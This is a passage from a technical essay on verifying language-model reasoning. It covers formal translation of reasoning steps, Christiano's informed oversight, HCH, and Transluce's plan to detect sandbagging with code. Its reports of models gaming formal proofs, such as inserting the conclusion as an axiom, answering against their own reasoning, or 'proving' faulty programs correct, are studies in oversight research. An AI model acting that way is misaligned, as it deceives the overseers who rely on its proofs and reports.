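Pause tokens let a model do more computation but add no sequential steps, because no result is fed back into the first layer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models with pause tokens failed to track states over longer sequences. Looped and recurrent transformers handled longer sequences than a standard transformer, but they also failed once the sequences were long enough. These models had only one layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about what larger ones could learn.

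Researchers can sometimes recover hidden steps if they know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chains that omitted some states. Linear classifiers could decode the next three states from the model's activations, so it had learned to work up to three moves ahead. But the researchers needed to know the correct states to train these classifiers. A successful classifier also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

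The 2026 studies show more about how much hidden reasoning can achieve than about how it works. The iGSM models that wrote no reasoning answered 88% of problems within the training range but only 25% of those with 15 operations, so their hidden computation worked mainly on short problems. Puduppully and colleagues did not try to extract the algorithm. Du and colleagues cite *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Text written after that point can't show how the model reached the answer.

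Feeding vectors back would also make some of these tests harder to run. Du and colleagues' measure depends on random variation between completions, but each vector in Hao and colleagues' design follows from the previous one without random choice. CRV needs someone to label each step as right or wrong, which is difficult if nobody can read the step. Researchers could still swap in a vector from another problem to test a hypothesis about what it stores, but they would have to form that hypothesis without the written states that suggest one for parity.

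## What a guarantee about language-based reasoning would need

Somani could prove properties of the quotation circuit because the task had a one-line specification, a fixed list of prompts and a single forward pass. Reasoning in text has none of these. A guarantee about it would need a specification for the claims in the text, a domain of inputs that people would count as equivalent, and a rule for joining one step to the next. It would also need an account of information that passes through activations rather than words, and a checker with the same knowledge as the model. Researchers have parts of each, mostly for mathematics and logic puzzles.

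### A specification for text

Nobody can specify good reasoning in general, but we can specify the narrower requirement that a single step follow from what came before. A program can check this once someone has translated the step into logic.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, have a language model do the translation. Their example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" becomes

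age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

An SMT solver then tests whether this formula contradicts the formulas established so far or follows from them. If it does neither, the language model proposes extra premises from the question, the source document or common sense, and the solver checks whether the step then follows. Here the missing premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If no acceptable premises are enough, the step counts as ungrounded. Some steps can't be translated into formulas.

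It is easy to misjudge what a formula rules out, even in a worked example. The paper wrongly adds that this premise would contradict a claim that Charlie is at most 15. An age of 12 satisfies both limits. The solver would find the claim unsupported, and a contradiction would also require a lower limit on Charlie's age.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions:

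| | Logic puzzles | Biomedical questions | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Chains that passed without extra premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Correct answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers overall | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

A pass is therefore some evidence that the answer is right, but most chains didn't pass. When the model could use the solver's feedback to revise its reasoning, the pass rate on logic puzzles rose to 60.1%, while overall accuracy fell to 74.1%. On the other two sets, accuracy rose by only 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. Revision reduced the number of unsupported and contradictory steps, but translation failures remained about as common.

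### Translations that repair mistakes

The solver checks only the formulas, so a wrong translation can let an incorrect step pass. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. Experts judged the system's translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In a typical case, a student forgets to transpose a matrix and multiplies two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. The statement doesn't compile in Lean, so the system revises it until it does, which removes the student's mistake.

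In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect such repairs without expert translations. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight translators then translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If it can prove the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the meaning.

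All four specialised translators did this often. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to repair false ones. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it less often. In one example, a step assumed that 3^x = 5 and reached a false conclusion. The translator declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable.

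The test gives only a lower limit on unfaithfulness. A translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score while discarding the steps' content. Cornish and colleagues also had to leave out 2,298 of the original 15,082 steps, such as "let x = 5", because they contain no claim that a prover could check.

### A valid proof may not be the model's reasoning

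In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models distort a formal translation to make a proof succeed. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, it usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof. In a second setup, where the model had to commit to its translation before writing the proof, GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself.

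Comparing the two stages reveals this trick. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the first, where there was no earlier translation to compare them with. One problem required the model to infer that someone who won in the place that hosted an event had won that event. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that writing the conclusion into the premise "would make the theorem trivial", then did so, and Lean accepted the proof.

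In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its written reasoning concluded that the answer was uncertain, but its final output was "true". The correct answer was "false". Another language model, acting as judge, missed the mistranslation.

Even if the translation is perfect, a proof covers only the relations between statements, not the model's weights. A model could guess an answer and then construct a valid proof of it. The answer would still be correct, but the proof would give no reason to expect the next answer to be right. Only the interventions described earlier can show whether the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote.

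### Inputs that count as the same

A guarantee about a word problem should hold for every wording of that problem, but there are too many to list. If ten words in a problem each have two acceptable substitutes, the problem has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, even without reordering any sentence. Ladner and Althoff's boxes of activations cover many paraphrases at once, but they can still miss some.

One could instead define the domain by meaning and count two prompts as equivalent if they translate into equivalent formulas. A proof about the formula would cover every wording of it. But the guarantee would also depend on the translator, and equivalence can depend on details that the text leaves open. For example, "at most 18" and "under 19" mean the same thing if ages are whole numbers, but not if someone can be 18 and a half.

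People's judgements of equivalence also aren't transitive. Readers may accept each of 20 small rewordings as harmless, even though the last sentence no longer means what the first one did. Mathematical equivalence must be transitive, so a proof needs a sharper boundary between equivalent and non-equivalent sentences than ordinary readers could supply.

Developers can reduce the set of inputs a guarantee must cover, for example by accepting requests only through a form with fixed fields. Paul Christiano considered a similar restriction for people who oversee AI systems. They would see only inputs from a set small enough for them to behave sensibly on every one. He noted that this would also keep them from using knowledge they can apply only when they read something longer.

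### Joining the steps

In program verification, each step has an assumption A about what it receives and a guarantee G about what it produces. Two consecutive steps fit together if

G_i ⇒ A_{i+1}

In the example about Charlie, one step guarantees that he is at most 18, which implies the benefit rule's assumption that he is under 21. If the rule also required him to be at least 16, the chain would fail even if both steps were correct.

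Feng and colleagues enforce this rule for their formulas by keeping all earlier results in one shared set with one vocabulary. Cornish and colleagues check each step along with the steps it depends on, but don't require the translations to be consistent across a whole solution, so one translation could treat *x* as a real number and the next as a natural number.

If the guarantees are only probable, long chains need very reliable steps. Suppose that each step is right 99.9% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the answer requires every step to be right. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of success is

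0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

For 99% reliability overall, each step may fail with a probability of at most

1 − 0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00001

That is about one failure in 100,000 steps. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 steps without a failure.

If step failures aren't independent, a per-step reliability of 99.9% barely constrains the reliability of a 1,000-step chain. The chain could be 99.9% reliable, if all the steps fail on the same problems, or it could fail on every problem, if no two steps fail on the same one. The stricter rate of one failure in 100,000 per step avoids this difficulty, because a chain of 1,000 such steps fails at most 1% of the time, however the errors are related.

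Checking each step helps, but how much depends on how reliable the checker is. *LeanSide* mistranslated 19% of incorrect steps. Suppose a checker misses the same share of wrong steps, and the model corrects every error the checker catches. The error rate per step then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,300, and a chain of 1,000 independent steps is right about 83% of the time.

These calculations are too pessimistic if the model detects its own errors and goes back to correct them, and too optimistic if later steps are harder than those tested, as they were for Zhang and colleagues' state-tracking model.

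### Information that bypasses the words

The rule for joining steps assumes that each step depends only on what the previous one declares. But a transformer reads all the text so far and may extract information from it that a human reader wouldn't. In the earlier experiments, one model seemed to recover the correct state from its activations when the written state was false, and another benefited from reasoning in scrambled word order.

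To state the missing condition, let s(h) be everything that a written history *h* officially passes on. For parity, this is the latest written state and the bits still to be read. The condition is

P(next step | h) = P(next step | h′) whenever s(h) = s(h′)

Researchers can test this by swapping in a different history with the same declared state, and a single clear difference in the model's behavior refutes it. No existing method proves it for a language model or bounds how badly it can fail.

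A developer can enforce part of the condition by running each step in a fresh context that contains only the declared state. The model then receives nothing else from earlier passes, including context that might have helped. The wording of the state can still carry hidden information. If the model chooses between two synonyms at each of 1,000 steps, those choices could carry up to 1,000 bits. The model also leaves the work inside each pass unwritten, including the reasons for choosing one step over another.

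### A checker that knows what the model knows

A complete record is of little use to a checker who can't judge it. Suppose a model proposes a chemical process and has learned that one by-product tends to explode. A reviewer who knows little chemistry might find every written step true and approve the plan. Christiano calls the task of giving an overseer enough knowledge to evaluate a model *informed oversight*. He argued the overseer would probably have to replicate or verify most of the cognitive work the model does implicitly.

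In 2019 Christiano tried to define what such an overseer would have to know, and called the property *ascription universality*. The overseer's beliefs are the answers it gives when someone asks. The model's beliefs are harder to identify, so he considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to its computation. A chess program, for instance, might count as having beliefs about which moves win or about which moves a human would make. The overseer has to be better informed than the model under all of these attributions.

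It would be too much to require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, since the model will sometimes be right by luck. Christiano's condition is instead about whom we should trust. Let E be our own expectations, E_A the overseer's, and E_C the beliefs attributed to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

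E[ X | Φ(E_A, E_C) ] = E[ E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C) ]

Suppose the overseer gives the chemical plan a 2% chance of causing an explosion, while the beliefs attributed to the model imply a 60% chance. If the overseer dominates the model, our own estimate should be 2% even after we learn both numbers, because the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the model to 60%. If the model's figure would still worry us, the overseer has missed something that led to it.

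An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation it might have to check when given only slightly more resources than that computation uses. Christiano presented this definition as preliminary. It doesn't settle which attributions of belief are reasonable, and it depends on whose expectations E represents. He also thought that none of the overseers he listed would plausibly qualify without additional mechanisms.

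### Insight without visible steps

One of the idealised overseers is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing them to copies of themselves, who can split them further. All the reasoning takes place in explicit questions and answers.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* objects that some successful reasoning doesn't seem to break down this way. The mathematician Ramanujan was once asked to find *n* and *x* for a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right. He immediately gave a continued fraction that solves the whole class of such problems, and said that the answer had come to his mind. With 288 houses, the numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706, so that solution is easy to check. Explaining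 how someone found an answer is much harder than checking it, and HCH would have to match the intuitions of an AI system that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did.

One commenter replied that HCH could analyze the theorem prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way, but doubted that HCH could do this efficiently. Understanding the prover might require a new theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, and the computation required could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the prover. Another commenter proposed a weaker standard, under which the overseer rejects any computation it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the computation's own running time. That would be safer, but it could rule out the most capable systems.

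A related objection concerned a model that predicts a property of a molecule. An overseer deriving the prediction step by step would have to simulate quantum mechanics, or invent the theory if it didn't know it. Learning to make the prediction directly from data could be far easier. Christiano answered that the overseer only needs to find whatever structure lets the model predict well, and he accepted that sometimes there may be none. For example, if someone hides a random circuit of 20 gates in a box and shows only its inputs and outputs, at some point the only option is to guess and check.

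Such opaque heuristics would need a separate argument that they are safe. Christiano worried mainly about a heuristic that pursues goals, and he expected that any such heuristic must have some internal structure. This is plausible, since choosing actions for their consequences takes some organised computation. But an overseer may not be able to find that structure with reasonable effort, since ARC still can't fully explain even its 432-parameter network.

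### Oversight questions as code

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan from 2026, proposes an overseer that wouldn't have to reproduce the model's reasoning. It would turn a question about the model into a Python experiment and predict the result. One such question is when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse when it believes it is being tested. In simplified form, the experiment looks like this:

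```python
normal = average_score(model, tasks)
tested = average_score(model, add_test_label(tasks))
output(normal - tested > 1.5)
output(kind_of_task)
```

Another language model scores the replies from 0 to 10. To find when the model sandbags, the overseer has to infer which kinds of task make the first output "true". The program prints the result before the kind of task, so a network trained to predict the next piece of text learns to infer the cause from the result.

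The plan calls for about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion training examples. Experiments could also edit activations or fine-tune the model. Transluce argues that the training data can't be wrong, because the answers come from running the programs. Its central hypothesis is that every well-defined oversight question can take this form. The plan sets out stages for testing the approach, starting with about 10,000 examples, but reports no results.

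Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether it represents the question correctly. The sandbagging experiment uses one explicit label and an arbitrary threshold, so it would fail to detect a model that recognises tests by subtler signs. The same translation problem arises with logical formulas, and the plan aims only for translations that human raters find accurate for most questions.

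Transluce also gives a test of whether a chain of thought affects the answer. The overseer writes eight plausible chains that support a different answer and has the model continue from each. If the model keeps its original answer more than half the time, the written reasoning may not affect the answer much. However, a model that reasons carefully might also keep its answer because it detects the flaw in the substitute chain.

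Anyone can run the code to confirm a case of sandbagging that the overseer finds. If it finds none, there is nothing to run, and one has to trust that the overseer, another opaque network, searched well. The approach could therefore produce convincing evidence of bad behaviour but could not guarantee its absence.

### Having the model write the program

A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* points out that an overseer who understood everything a model was learning would in effect be programming it through small nudges, and might do better to use ordinary programming methods. For some tasks, a developer can already ask the model for a program, check it, and run it in place of the model's reasoning.

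This removes several of the difficulties. The program's state is explicit, each operation has a defined meaning, and the steps can be joined by the usual rules of program verification. A correct loop for tracking states works for inputs of any length, unlike Zhang and colleagues' transformer. Once the program is running, nothing can pass through the model's activations.

The program still needs a specification, and if it is written in a mainstream language, it usually also needs to be translated. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) had an AI agent translate Python programs into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. One program is supposed to add 1 to every element of a list and then average the list. A faulty version adds 1 only once, to the total, so for a list of two zeros it returns 1/2 instead of 1. The verifier can confirm this counterexample, which is stronger evidence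 of a bug than a failed proof attempt.

Lahiri tested the method on 103 correct and 103 faulty programs, with a median length of seven lines. It gave a verdict on 128 of them, and 92% of those verdicts were right. Most of the errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs the program should accept. The method translates in separate stages that have no access to the goal, to keep the agent from changing the program to make the proof easier. An agent without these stages "proved" 98% of the programs in each group correct.

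Even a verified program doesn't show how the model itself solves the task. If asked for a program that adds two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably write `a + b`, which contains neither of the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model. This is acceptable if the program does all the additions from then on, but verifying the program gives no assurance about sums the model computes without it.

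Many uses of language models have no such program, because they depend on judgements that nobody can specify in code, such as whether a summary is fair. A program can call a language model to make those judgements, but the guarantee then covers only the code around the call.
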